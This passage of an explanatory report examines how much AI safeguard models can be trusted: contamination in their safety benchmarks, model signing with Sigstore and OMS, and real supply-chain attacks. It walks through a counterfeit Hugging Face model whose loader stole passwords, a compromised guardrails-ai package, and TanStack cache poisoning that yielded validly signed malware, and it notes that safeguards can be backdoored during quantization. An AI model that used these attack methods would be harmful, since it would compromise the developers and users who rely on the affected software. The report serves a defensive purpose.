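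The F1 of zero is also odd because Neves and colleagues present it as the detector's best score at any threshold. A detector with a low enough threshold flags everything, which on this test gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Their search must have missed the low thresholds. Their own detector, GuardNet, scored 0.714 on the same prompts, not far above 0.667, and flagged 53% of the harmless ones.

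All ten authors work for Quickium, the Brazilian company that developed GuardNet, so they had an interest in showing a rival's weakness. Their sample of 50 is very small, and they describe it as a feasibility test that can't support statistical claims. Protect AI reported a much milder decline, from 99.93% accuracy on its evaluation set to 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used in training.

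Neves and colleagues call the JailbreakBench prompts "unseen", but Young put the same benchmark among the public prompts that safeguards might have memorised, and Sun and colleagues trained on it. Whether a prompt is unseen depends on the safeguard, so readers can't tell from a benchmark's name or publication date.

### GuardNet's development log

The most useful part of the GuardNet paper for provenance may be its log of successive versions. After version 4, the team checked the licences of its training data and found sources it couldn't freely use. It retrained on the rest, and F1 fell by about 0.16. Training for longer on the reduced data recovered only 0.023. The team concluded that the removed sources contained kinds of attack that the remaining data lacked.

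Version 7 was a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) "with uncertain provenance". The team left it out of its comparisons because it could not guarantee that the result was reproducible. If a small team can lose track of where its own file came from during a single project, a customer who downloads the finished product has little hope of tracing its origin.

The final GuardNet combines three models, including version 3, which the team trained before the licence check. Neves and colleagues don't explain whether version 3's data would have passed. Customers with the log can see that version 3 predates the check and ask about its data, which they wouldn't know to do from the final score alone.

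### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin, of the security company Zenity, found that detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar prompts even when contamination is an unlikely cause. The study used about 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts from 18 public datasets. Fomin trained a small classifier rather than a complete safeguard model. The classifier's input was a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt.

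Researchers usually test such a classifier by setting aside some prompts from every dataset. Fomin compared this with a stricter method called leave-one-dataset-out, which works as follows:

1. Remove one dataset completely.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset that was missing.
4. Repeat until each dataset has had its turn.

The result is an AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The classifier's AUC was 0.996 with the usual method and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points on a 100-point scale.

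Scores fall further on some individual datasets. One consists of harmless emails from the energy company Enron. The classifier got 99.2% of them right when it had trained on other Enron emails, but 82.6% when it had trained on none. It may have learned partly that text in the style of an Enron email is safe. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two similar ones, 11 were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing that a prompt came from one of these was enough to label it correctly. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

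Fomin does not claim that these clues cause the whole gap. Removing the most suspicious ones barely changed the result, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues ran separate controlled experiments on detectors of the same type and also found that they learn superficial patterns instead of what makes a prompt harmful.

Direct copying doesn't seem to explain the lower scores. Fomin found no malicious prompts that appeared in more than one dataset, though near-copies within a single dataset could still have helped under the usual method. Qwen3Guard could therefore have lost many of its points without having seen a test prompt, if its training data resembled the public collections in style. A useful training list would have to name the source datasets, so that testers could choose prompts from elsewhere, and also support a search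 for copies.

Applying leave-one-dataset-out evaluation to a full safeguard would mean fine-tuning it again for every dataset, which takes a lot of compute and requires access to the training data. The evaluation also doesn't measure how well a safeguard handles attackers who adapt their prompts to it.

### Searching for overlap

A publisher can look for contamination by comparing n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. "Which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed?" has nine words, so it contains two 8-grams, one starting at "which" and the other at "cleaning". If either appears in the training data, an 8-gram check flags the question. Unlike a hash of the whole prompt, the check can still find a match after someone has added a sentence at the end.

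Sun and colleagues used this method for Tri-Guard, which reviews the plans of AI agents before they act. They compared its fine-tuning data with six groups of text from two benchmarks, covering test tasks and descriptions of the tools agents could use. They looked for matching runs of seven lengths, from one word to 13. Short runs matched often, as they would in any two English texts, but the overlap fell to zero at 10 words and was still zero at 13. Publishing the results for every length is good practice because it shows readers that the researchers didn't pick a convenient one. They also took their training and test tasks from different benchmarks, which guards against some of the problems that Fomin found.

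The check has several blind spots:

- It can't match a prompt that is shorter than the run. The nine-word cleaning question would pass a 10-gram check even if the training data contained an exact copy.
- It misses paraphrases and translations. "What household cleaners are dangerous to combine?" shares no two-word run with the original question. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite many of their training tasks, which could hide a match.
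- It covers only the data that someone searches. Tri-Guard's fine-tuning data passed, but the check did not include the data behind its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, or behind GPT-5.4, which wrote the feedback that Tri-Guard learned to imitate.

Paraphrase is a serious weakness of n-gram checks, which look for matching wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for tasks that matched benchmark questions in meaning but not in wording. A 13-gram check would have removed only 6.09% of the duplicates they confirmed for one coding benchmark and 0.10% for another. They then trained models on data in which about 4 in every 10,000 items were rewritten questions from a reasoning benchmark, a rate they considered realistic. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points, even on benchmark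 questions that had no duplicate in the training data. Nobody has shown that the same happens with safety prompts, but these results give little reason to treat passing an n-gram check as proof that a test is uncontaminated.

They could do this only because Olmo 3's data is open. They also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of one logic benchmark in it, and Olmo's developers then corrected the mistake. For a closed model, readers have to rely on the publisher's own search. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open language models, describes a thorough search of all their training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks. Matches were rare, at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data, and the developers set out to remove those affecting the 18 benchmarks they report. A small percentage doesn't rule out serious contamination, because a few hundred documents in a huge collection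 could contain an entire benchmark. For a safeguard, the share of test prompts that appear in the training data is a more useful number.

### Same weights, different score

A safeguard's score depends on how the tester runs it, even with a clean set of test prompts. Young tested five of the safeguards by giving each one all the test prompts in seven templates, including the safeguard's own.

| Safeguard | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) | Range (points) |
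|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.1 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 54.3 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |

ShieldGemma-2B scored 63.2% with its own template, so a tester could make it look better or much worse by changing the template while keeping the same weights. Young suggests that stability across templates may indicate that a safeguard will cope with new prompts. The study's results count against this, since Qwen3Guard-8B was the most stable of the five models and had the largest gap.

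Some safeguards also answered prompts instead of giving the verdict the template requested. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did this in 11.1% of cases and Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%. The tester has to decide whether to count such replies as safe, unsafe or neither, and that choice can change the score.

A safeguard's score also depends on its threshold or mode. GuardNet's F1 on its 50-prompt test was about 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65. Neves and colleagues warn against choosing a threshold on the test set, but their chart of successive versions shows each version's best score on that same test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a comparison of several safeguards, uses Qwen3Guard's "strict" mode because it scored highest, and it names the mode, so readers can repeat the test. A company that runs Qwen3Guard in another mode may get a different result.

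### A test record that others can check

A publisher could put the details that affect a score into a short, signed record. This example is invented:

```
weights         sha256 e42b96...08d5
template        sha256 50aa17...e9b2
policy          version 3.1, sha256 c7d204...11fa
threshold       0.65, chosen on separate prompts
no verdict      counted as unsafe
test set        sha256 8b3e6f...72c0
                1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless
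overlap check   8-grams, fine-tuning data only
                3 of 2,000 test prompts matched
missed harm     180 of 1,000
false alarms    40 of 1,000
```

The hashes of the weights, template and policy identify the exact configuration that produced the score. A customer whose files give different hashes knows that the score may not apply. The policy also defines which answers are correct, which matters for borderline prompts such as the question about household chemicals.

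Like a hash of training data, a hash of the test set commits the publisher to one file while keeping the prompts private, so that nobody can train on them. It would also have exposed the confusion over Young's totals, because anyone with the file could have counted the prompts. The line on overlap should state which data the publisher searched. If it lists only fine-tuning data, readers can tell that the base model may have been trained on the test prompts.

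The publisher's signature shows who vouches for the record, but the publisher could still have invented the results. Customers can rerun the test if they have the prompts, or they can rely on results from an outside laboratory or from a test performed inside protected hardware.

The record should list the rates of missed harmful prompts and false alarms separately because a useless safeguard can still have high overall accuracy. In Young's study, the llamas-community upload passed 99.4% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% of harmful ones. On a test with nine harmless prompts for every harmful one, its accuracy would be about 90% at those rates.

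## The counterfeit OpenAI Privacy Filter and the signing of model files

Even an accurate and complete test record does not help someone who has downloaded different files. In May 2026, attackers exploited this with a counterfeit of Privacy Filter, a small OpenAI model that finds and removes personal data in text. A company might run such a model over customer emails before storing them.

OpenAI released the real model in late April, according to The Hacker News (2026), and published it on Hugging Face as openai/privacy-filter. Soon afterwards an account named Open-OSS published Open-OSS/privacy-filter. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in the second repository and reported it to Hugging Face, which took it down.

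### How the counterfeit worked

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a model card that the attackers had copied almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own PDF. Only the instructions differed. They told users to download the whole repository and run a file, start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS. The attack then went as follows:

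1. The loader ran some decoy code, with a dummy model and fake training output, to look like an ordinary program for loading a model.
2. It called a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity`. Despite the name, the function checked no checksums. It turned off a security check on web connections and fetched a command from a public text-sharing site.
3. The command ran in a hidden window and downloaded a second script. This script asked for administrator rights and told Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the file it would download next.
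4. That file collected saved passwords, browser cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots, and sent them to the attackers.

On Linux and macOS, the third step failed without an error message. Windows users who had run any of the files may have lost personal data, and HiddenLayer advised them to wipe their computers and replace every password stored on them.

The attackers could change the command on the text-sharing site at any time without editing the repository, so the hash of loader.py would stay the same whatever the loader installed. Keeping the malware elsewhere may also have helped them get past Hugging Face's defences. The company scans every file in a repository for malware, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, but the password stealer was never in the repository.

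### Downloads and likes

The counterfeit reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fit neither pattern.

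Some news reports treated the download count as the number of computers affected. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* said the malware had reached more than 240,000 computers. The number of victims is unknown and probably far smaller, because a script can download a repository thousands of times and only Windows users who ran the files were at risk.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April. They used the names of popular models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and contained a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same address. Some of the accounts that had liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed the account that uploaded them.

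Anyone can copy a model card, and anyone with enough automated accounts can make a repository look popular. Developers commonly rely on model cards and popularity when they choose a model. The attackers could not copy OpenAI's account name, which users could have compared with a link on OpenAI's website. They also could not have produced OpenAI's digital signature without its signing key or login.

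### Signing a model step by step

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for signing models, called the OpenSSF Model Signing specification. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), written by people from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, explains how it works. HiddenLayer later found the counterfeit.

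1. **Hash every file.** The signing program computes a hash for each file in the model's folder, including the weights, settings and tokenizer.
2. **Write a manifest.** The program lists the files and their hashes in a single document, the manifest.
3. **Sign the manifest.** One signature covers the whole list, and so indirectly covers every file on it.
4. **Publish the signature.** The manifest and signature go into a small separate file, which the publisher uploads with the model. The model's own files stay as they were, so the method works for any file format.
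5. **Verify.** The recipient checks who signed the manifest and whether the signature is valid, then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the list.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying a model straight after download and again just before loading it. Hashing a very large model takes time, so CoSAI suggests splitting large files into parts that a computer can hash in parallel.

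With a single signed manifest, verification fails if someone combines the weights from one release with the settings from another. If the publisher signed each file separately instead, every signature in that mixture would still be valid.

The manifest protects only the files it lists. This especially affects safeguard models, whose verdicts can depend on a prompt template as well as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs the weights but not the templates or other auxiliary files. Signing the whole release, and verifying it when the model runs, would prevent the attack. The paper reports that publishers on open model hubs rarely do this, because they treat templates as code that users will want to edit.

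Even a complete manifest from the publisher can't cover choices a customer makes later, such as a new threshold or a rewritten policy. The customer would have to sign a second manifest for its own configuration. CoSAI also wants publishers to sign claims about a model's properties, such as its test scores.

### Signing with a login instead of a key

A publisher that signs with a private key has to protect it for years, because anyone who steals it can sign as the publisher. Sigstore, an open-source project, offers a way to avoid keeping a long-term key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this "keyless" method as the default for models, and the process works like this:

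1. The publisher, or the program that runs its training, logs in with an existing account.
2. Sigstore confirms the login and issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.
3. The publisher signs the manifest.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log.
5. The certificate expires, and the publisher has no long-term key for anyone to steal.

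A recipient can still verify the model years later because the publisher uploads proof of the log entry with the signature. The recipient can use that proof to confirm that the publisher signed the model while the certificate was valid.

The log also lets a company look for signatures that it didn't authorise. If an employee secretly signed an altered model in the company's name, or an intruder did so after taking over the company's signing account, anyone could find the entry in the log. The log doesn't prevent these signatures, though, and somebody has to monitor it to notice them.

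### A changed file and a wrong signer

Suppose a laboratory signs the small safeguard from the first section, and an attacker later changes one weight in a copy of it. A customer who verifies the copy gets these results (the values are invented):

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7d1f0a...c93e | 7d1f0a...c93e | Yes |
| model.safetensors | e42b96...08d5 | 5b03d1...77fa | No |
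| tokenizer.json | 19c7e8...ab60 | 19c7e8...ab60 | Yes |

The signature is still valid because nobody has changed the manifest. Verification fails because the second file no longer matches its hash. If the attacker updated that hash in the manifest, all three files would match but the signature would be invalid.

The check could have failed because of an attack, a damaged download or an update that the laboratory forgot to sign. The customer can't tell which from the failure alone, so they should not use the file until they know more.

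The attacker could instead discard the laboratory's signature, write a new manifest for the altered files, and sign it with their own login. Every hash would match, the signature would be valid, and Sigstore's public log would contain a genuine entry for it. According to the documentation for the signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*, an ordinary Google or GitHub login is enough to sign a model.

The only thing wrong is the signer's identity. In Maruseac and colleagues' Sigstore example, the user enters the identity they expect and the service that handles its login. The check fails if the customer enters the laboratory's identity, but passes if they copy the identity from the attacker's model card. They may then trust the altered model more than they would have trusted an unsigned one.

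Customers therefore need to learn the signer's correct identity from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. IBM publishes it on its website. For Granite models up to version 4.2, the signer is Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and users must also name IBM's own login service when verifying a signature.

From Granite 5.0 onward, IBM uses a certificate that leads back to DigiCert, which issues certificates to many organisations. IBM's command checks the connection to DigiCert and prints three certificate fingerprints, which users have to compare with those on IBM's website. Without that comparison, another DigiCert customer's signature might pass the rest of the check. A system set up to accept only the old email identity would reject a genuine Granite 5.0 model until someone updated the rule.

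### Whether signing would have stopped the counterfeit

Suppose OpenAI had signed the real Privacy Filter. The attackers would have had three obvious options.

The counterfeit's publishers could have released it without a signature. Few people would have noticed, because most who download models are used to unsigned files.

The attackers could have signed the files themselves as Open-OSS. The signature would have been valid and, like the fake likes, would have made the repository look more legitimate. They had already named a malicious function after a checksum test, so they would probably have been willing to provide a valid signature too.

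The attackers could instead have copied OpenAI's signature along with its files. This is the only case in which checking for a valid signature could have exposed the fraud without the user considering who had signed. OpenAI's manifest would not have listed the added loader, and IBM, for example, instructs users to make sure, before they verify, that nobody has added, removed or changed a file. But users would have had to run the check before the loader, and the attackers wrote the counterfeit's instructions.

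A signature would have protected people who specifically required OpenAI's. A company could enforce this by allowing its machines to load only models signed by publishers on an approved list. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool for checking signatures in Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run software across many machines. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) explains that the tool adds a verification step to programs that an administrator has labelled for it.

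Such a rule would keep the counterfeit off the company's servers. It would not protect a developer who first tried the model on a Windows laptop, because the malware ran as an ordinary script and did not require loading a model. The company would also have to control which scripts its employees can run.

Hugging Face could have protected more people than any single company. CoSAI suggests that model hubs check signatures after each upload and reject models with invalid signatures or with files missing from the manifest. That rule would have let through a counterfeit that Open-OSS had signed correctly. If Hugging Face also linked well-known publishers to their signing identities, it could put a warning on any page that presents a model as OpenAI's without OpenAI's signature. The copied card would have been easy to detect because it matched the original almost word for word.

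The warning would also appear on some honest uploads, including the compressed copies that volunteers make for smaller computers. It would still be accurate, because OpenAI didn't sign those files either. Banning such copies would do more harm than the warning, since many people depend on them.

For anyone downloading directly from Hugging Face, checking that the account name was "openai" would have worked about as well as checking a signature, with much less effort. Signatures are more useful when a company keeps a copy of a model on its own servers or gets one from a supplier. Unlike the account name, the publisher's signature stays with the files, so the company can check the copy wherever it came from. The company still has to trust the publisher, since a valid signature can cover malicious code, as it did at SolarWinds.

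### Publishers that sign their models

NVIDIA has the most established signing practice. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge, and customers can download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate to check a model themselves.

Customers who want to verify a model's signature have to do it themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's packaged software for running models, automatically compares checksums after a download. This catches damaged files but doesn't verify the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* found more generally that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but that enforcement when a company downloads and serves a model "remains manual".

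A signature in NVIDIA's catalogue doesn't always come from the model's developer. One of NVIDIA's illustrations shows the badge on Llama 3.1, which Meta made. The signature is good evidence that NVIDIA published that copy, but customers have to trust that NVIDIA got the right files from Meta. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, similarly tells customers to check its packaged version of a Granite model with Red Hat's key.

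CoSAI's claim that signing completely removes the risk of a distributor altering a model is true only when the original developer has signed the model and the customer checks that signature. If the distributor's signature is the only one, a dishonest distributor can alter the model before signing it.

IBM signs its Granite language models but doesn't mention Granite Guardian in its instructions, and NVIDIA doesn't mention a signature in its model card for Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. Customers therefore can't tell from these documents whether either company signs its safeguards on Hugging Face, although both have done a lot for model signing.

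Google helped develop both the specification and the software. Google (2025) argued for signing a model during training and verifying it before every use, assuming that nobody has compromised the training machines. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experimental prototype at Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share models and datasets. The prototype signed each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's Kaggle account, and showed the result on the site. The case study doesn't say that Google signs its own open models, such as Gemma or ShieldGemma.

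Automatic signing would greatly increase the number of signed models, because uploaders would have nothing extra to do. OpenSSF says users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a "spoofed account". The prototype limits who can sign for an organisation, so an impostor could not sign as OpenAI. But Open-OSS could presumably have signed under its own name, and its page would then have shown the same "signed" status as a genuine release. A badge would be harder to misuse if it showed the signer's name and whether the site had confirmed the signer's identity.

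### What Hugging Face displays

In July 2026, the security features listed in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* included scans for malware and leaked passwords, scanners from two outside security companies, and commit signing. The list had no entry for model signatures.

Users can sign their commits (recorded changes to a repository) with a key, and Hugging Face marks those with a valid signature as "Verified". Hugging Face explains that users must first upload the matching public key to their account. The mark therefore shows that a change came from someone with a key that the account holder chose, but not who the account holder is. The people behind Open-OSS could have obtained it in a few minutes.

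Publishers can still upload a model signature as an ordinary file, as IBM does, and users can check it on their own computers. No documented feature requires publishers to provide a signature or users to check one.

NVIDIA may soon be able to change this. On 3 September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) says that NVIDIA can help improve the platform's reliability and safety but doesn't mention signing. NVIDIA already runs a signed catalogue of models it publishes itself, but Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models from a huge number of accounts, most of which NVIDIA can't easily identify.

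Known attacks affect a tiny share of those models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and reported five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. Some of those downloads may not have led to infections, although the title counts them all as victims.

In that study's main campaign, the attackers changed their files after uploading them. They first hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of the model file, then later edited the chat template in the same file so that the model would print a command for unpacking the hidden program. A user who had saved the file's original hash could have noticed the later change, but a signature would not have revealed it to a new user, because the attackers could have signed each version themselves.

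### Signatures on quantized models

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, with the weights stored at lower precision, rather than the files the publisher signed. The copy has a different hash, so the publisher's signature doesn't apply to it. CoSAI recommends that whoever makes the copy sign it.

The new signature shows who made the copy, but not whether they made it faithfully. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest volunteer could add a backdoor while quantizing a model, and their signature on the result would still be valid. Proving that the copy is faithful requires quantizing the original weights again and comparing the two files, as in a reproducible build.

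Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular file format for quantized models. Two had no suitable weight file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed for a planned rebuild. The necessary weights and calibration data were probably available for up to 148 of them, but none fully described the software environment that produced the file. Nineteen model cards listed the version of the quantization program, but none listed the compiler or its relevant settings.

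Such small details matter because of rounding. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to calculate 1.23 × 1.05 + 0.004:

- With two roundings, 1.2915 becomes 1.29. Adding 0.004 gives 1.294, which rounds to 1.29.
- With one rounding, the exact total of 1.2955 rounds to 1.30.

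During quantization, such a difference can make the program choose a different scale for a whole block of weights. Two honest people can therefore start from the same model and produce files with different hashes, and someone comparing only the hashes can't tell whether a file was tampered with.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four repositories, all by the same volunteer. Using only the information on the model cards, they matched one. They added two details missing from the cards, the compiler setting that controls this kind of rounding and the precision chosen for each part of the model. Seven of the eight files then matched exactly on an Intel-type (x86) processor, and five on an ARM processor. The eighth was made with an older version of the program, whose output also depended on the exact type of processor.

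Fixing the compiler setting in advance would remove most of this uncertainty. In a test on one model, doing so raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

The person who makes a quantized copy should also share the calibration file, which estimates how important each weight is. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same text and model, but none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. When they used their version, 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights came out different.

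In one test, Liu and Tsai rebuilt a 4-bit copy of Granite 4.2, from a series that IBM signs. Using the information on the card, the rebuild matched 263 of the copy's 363 blocks of weights, and with the precision settings it matched all 363. This nearly connected the copy to IBM's signature, but the rebuild started from the volunteer's own full-precision file, which someone had already converted from IBM's format. A checker would have to repeat that conversion too. Liu and Tsai did so for one Qwen model but didn't test it for Granite.

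Volunteers have published compressed versions of Llama Guard, so the same problem affects safeguards. A successful rebuild would show that nobody had tampered with the model during compression, but not that the original was safe. Checking whether the compressed version catches as much harm as the original requires a new test.

### Signatures on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning also produces new weights, which need a new signature. Unlike quantization, it is a form of training, so a checker usually can't repeat it and get a matching hash. If a company fine-tunes a signed safeguard and signs the result, customers can confirm which company released it, but the signature alone doesn't show which model the company started with.

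CoSAI suggests linking the signatures by including the old model's hash in the record for the new one. Customers could then trace a model back through each company that had changed it and verify every signature. But the link is still a claim by the company that did the fine-tuning. That company could name a respected base model and use another, and both signatures would remain valid.

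## The compromised guardrails-ai package and the limits of build provenance

Users could have spotted the counterfeit Privacy Filter by checking the account name. Four days after HiddenLayer reported the counterfeit, attackers put malware into guardrails-ai, a genuine safety component, and distributed the infected version under the component's own name on its own download page.

The compromised package, guardrails-ai, is an open-source Python library that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. A developer might use it to stop a shopping assistant from giving out a customer's address. Cesarano and Monperrus name it as their example of software that enforces policies on inputs and outputs. Its maintainers distribute it through PyPI, the public index most Python programmers use to install packages.

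### Fifteen added lines

An attacker published version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026. Security researchers identified the malicious package within about two hours, according to the maintainers' advisory, which is listed in the public OSV vulnerability database as *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026).

Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* compared the compromised release with version 0.10.0 and found about 15 new lines in a single file, which Python runs whenever a program imports the library. On Linux, those lines downloaded and ran a second program. As with the fake Privacy Filter, the attackers kept the main program outside the package. According to OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), the malware stole credentials and used them to spread to other packages.

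Gurucul also relays the maintainers' explanation of how the attacker got in:

1. Someone stole an employee's access token for GitHub, the site where the project keeps its source code. Such a token works like a password.
2. The attacker used it to start automated jobs in several of the organisation's repositories.
3. Those jobs exposed the secrets that the maintainers used for publishing.
4. The attacker used the secrets to upload version 0.10.1 to PyPI.

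PyPI then quarantined the project. Quarantine lets administrators mark a project as potentially harmful and keep people from easily installing it (PyPI, *Project Quarantine*, 2024). This also blocked the clean version, 0.10.0, so the maintainers told users to install it from GitHub in the meantime. The incident is listed as CVE-2026-45758 in the public catalogue of security flaws, where NIST, the US standards agency, lists 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 as unaffected.

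The maintainers found no requests to their servers from the malicious version and no evidence that user data had leaked through their systems. These findings provide little evidence about what users lost, because the malware did not need to contact those servers. The advisory also describes the affected users as those who installed the version on 11 May, which is the correct date in the United States. The attacker uploaded the file at 2 a.m. on 12 May in London, so a European company that searched its records for 11 May could miss an infection.

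Since no other file had changed, the library's safety checks presumably kept working. An application could have filtered every prompt correctly while the malware copied its passwords. The attacker could also have used those 15 lines to switch off a check. Researchers might have taken much longer to notice that, because it requires no download or suspicious network connection.

### Whether the release had an attestation

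PyPI lets publishers attach attestations to their packages but doesn't require them. Neither the maintainers' advisory nor Gurucul mentions one for version 0.10.1, and the attacker's method suggests there was none. Someone who has stolen publishing secrets can upload a file from any computer, without using a build service that would generate an attestation. However, the attacker could also start jobs in the project's repositories, and one of those might have been able to produce a valid attestation.

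A missing attestation is a warning only if users expect to find one. If every earlier release had carried an attestation from the project's usual build service, an installer could have automatically refused 0.10.1 for lacking one. But a rule requiring attestations would have blocked the whole library if the earlier releases had none, and most developers would have turned it off.

### Comparing the package with its source

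Even without an attestation, users could have downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it, and found the added lines by comparing each file with the project's public source code. *PyPI*, an entry in the security company Safety's database, confirms that version 0.10.1 differed from the legitimate source. Gurucul found the same lines by comparing two releases. A new version whose only change is an instruction to fetch and run a program from an unfamiliar address would worry most programmers who read it.

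Attackers in the same campaign uploaded version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python library of the French AI company Mistral. Mistral (2026) reports that this package, too, ran a malicious script on import and was available for roughly three hours. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package*, the project's public repository contained no tag, commit or release run for version 2.4.6. Comparing the release with the repository would therefore have raised suspicion before anyone read any code.

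Comparing packages with their source code is harder across a whole package index because legitimate packages often differ from their source too. Build tools insert version numbers or compress readable code. A checker then has to repeat the build before making the comparison.

The public source also has to be genuine. Projects usually mark each release with a tag, a label that points to one state of the source code, and on GitHub people with enough access can normally move a tag. In March 2026 attackers did this to Trivy, a widely used tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* notes that v0.35.0 was the only tag the attacker could not replace, because the maintainers had made that release immutable. The other 76 tags were not protected this way. Anyone who checked a package against a replaced tag would have been comparing it with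 code the attacker chose. It is safer to record the hash of the source when it is known to be good and compare against that.

### SLSA's build levels

A build attestation saves users from having to compare every package themselves. How far they can trust this record depends on its SLSA level, and SLSA's *Build* defines four:

| Level | Requirement | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
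| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

At Level 1, the record may be unsigned, so an attacker could write a false one. At Level 2, the build runs on a hosted platform such as GitHub's, and the platform signs the record. A stranger who publishes a lookalike package can't obtain a signed record that names the real project's repository, and neither can a thief who has only the upload password and alters the package on a laptop.

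Level 2 still allows one build to interfere with another. Build platforms often keep a cache, a store of downloaded files that saves later builds from fetching them again. If an attacker can write to the cache, the next build may run the attacker's files. Level 3 therefore requires isolation:

- A build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, including the key that signs the records.
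- A build must not be able to influence the environment of a later build.

At Level 2, users have to trust every developer who can influence the build. At Level 3, they trust the platform instead.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

Less than six hours before the guardrails-ai upload, the same campaign compromised TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building websites. OSV's *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) records 84 malicious versions across 42 packages, all published between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI.

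TanStack published a detailed account the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. In outline, the attack went as follows:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated job ran the proposed code to measure its effect on file size, before any maintainer had approved it.
2. The code left altered files in a cache that TanStack's release job also used. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it.
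3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted a harmless change from someone else. This started the release job, which loaded the altered files.
4. The malware took a short-lived login token from the job's memory and published the packages with it.

The attacker did not steal an npm password or edit the release instructions. The malicious packages came with attestations that had valid Sigstore signatures. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) includes one of these attestations, which lists GitHub's build machines, TanStack's repository, the usual release workflow and the main branch. These details were accurate because the packages did come from the job it describes.

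Kurmi also compares a clean version of one package with a malicious one:

| | Clean version | Malicious version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 101 | 124 |
| Unpacked size | 867,818 bytes | 3,209,621 bytes |
| Large unexplained script | No | Yes |
| Extra dependency on the attacker's code | No | Yes |
| Publisher | TanStack's release process | TanStack's release process |

The package had nearly quadrupled in size, so anyone who looked at its contents would have seen that something was wrong. Checking only the publisher and the attestation would not have revealed the problem.

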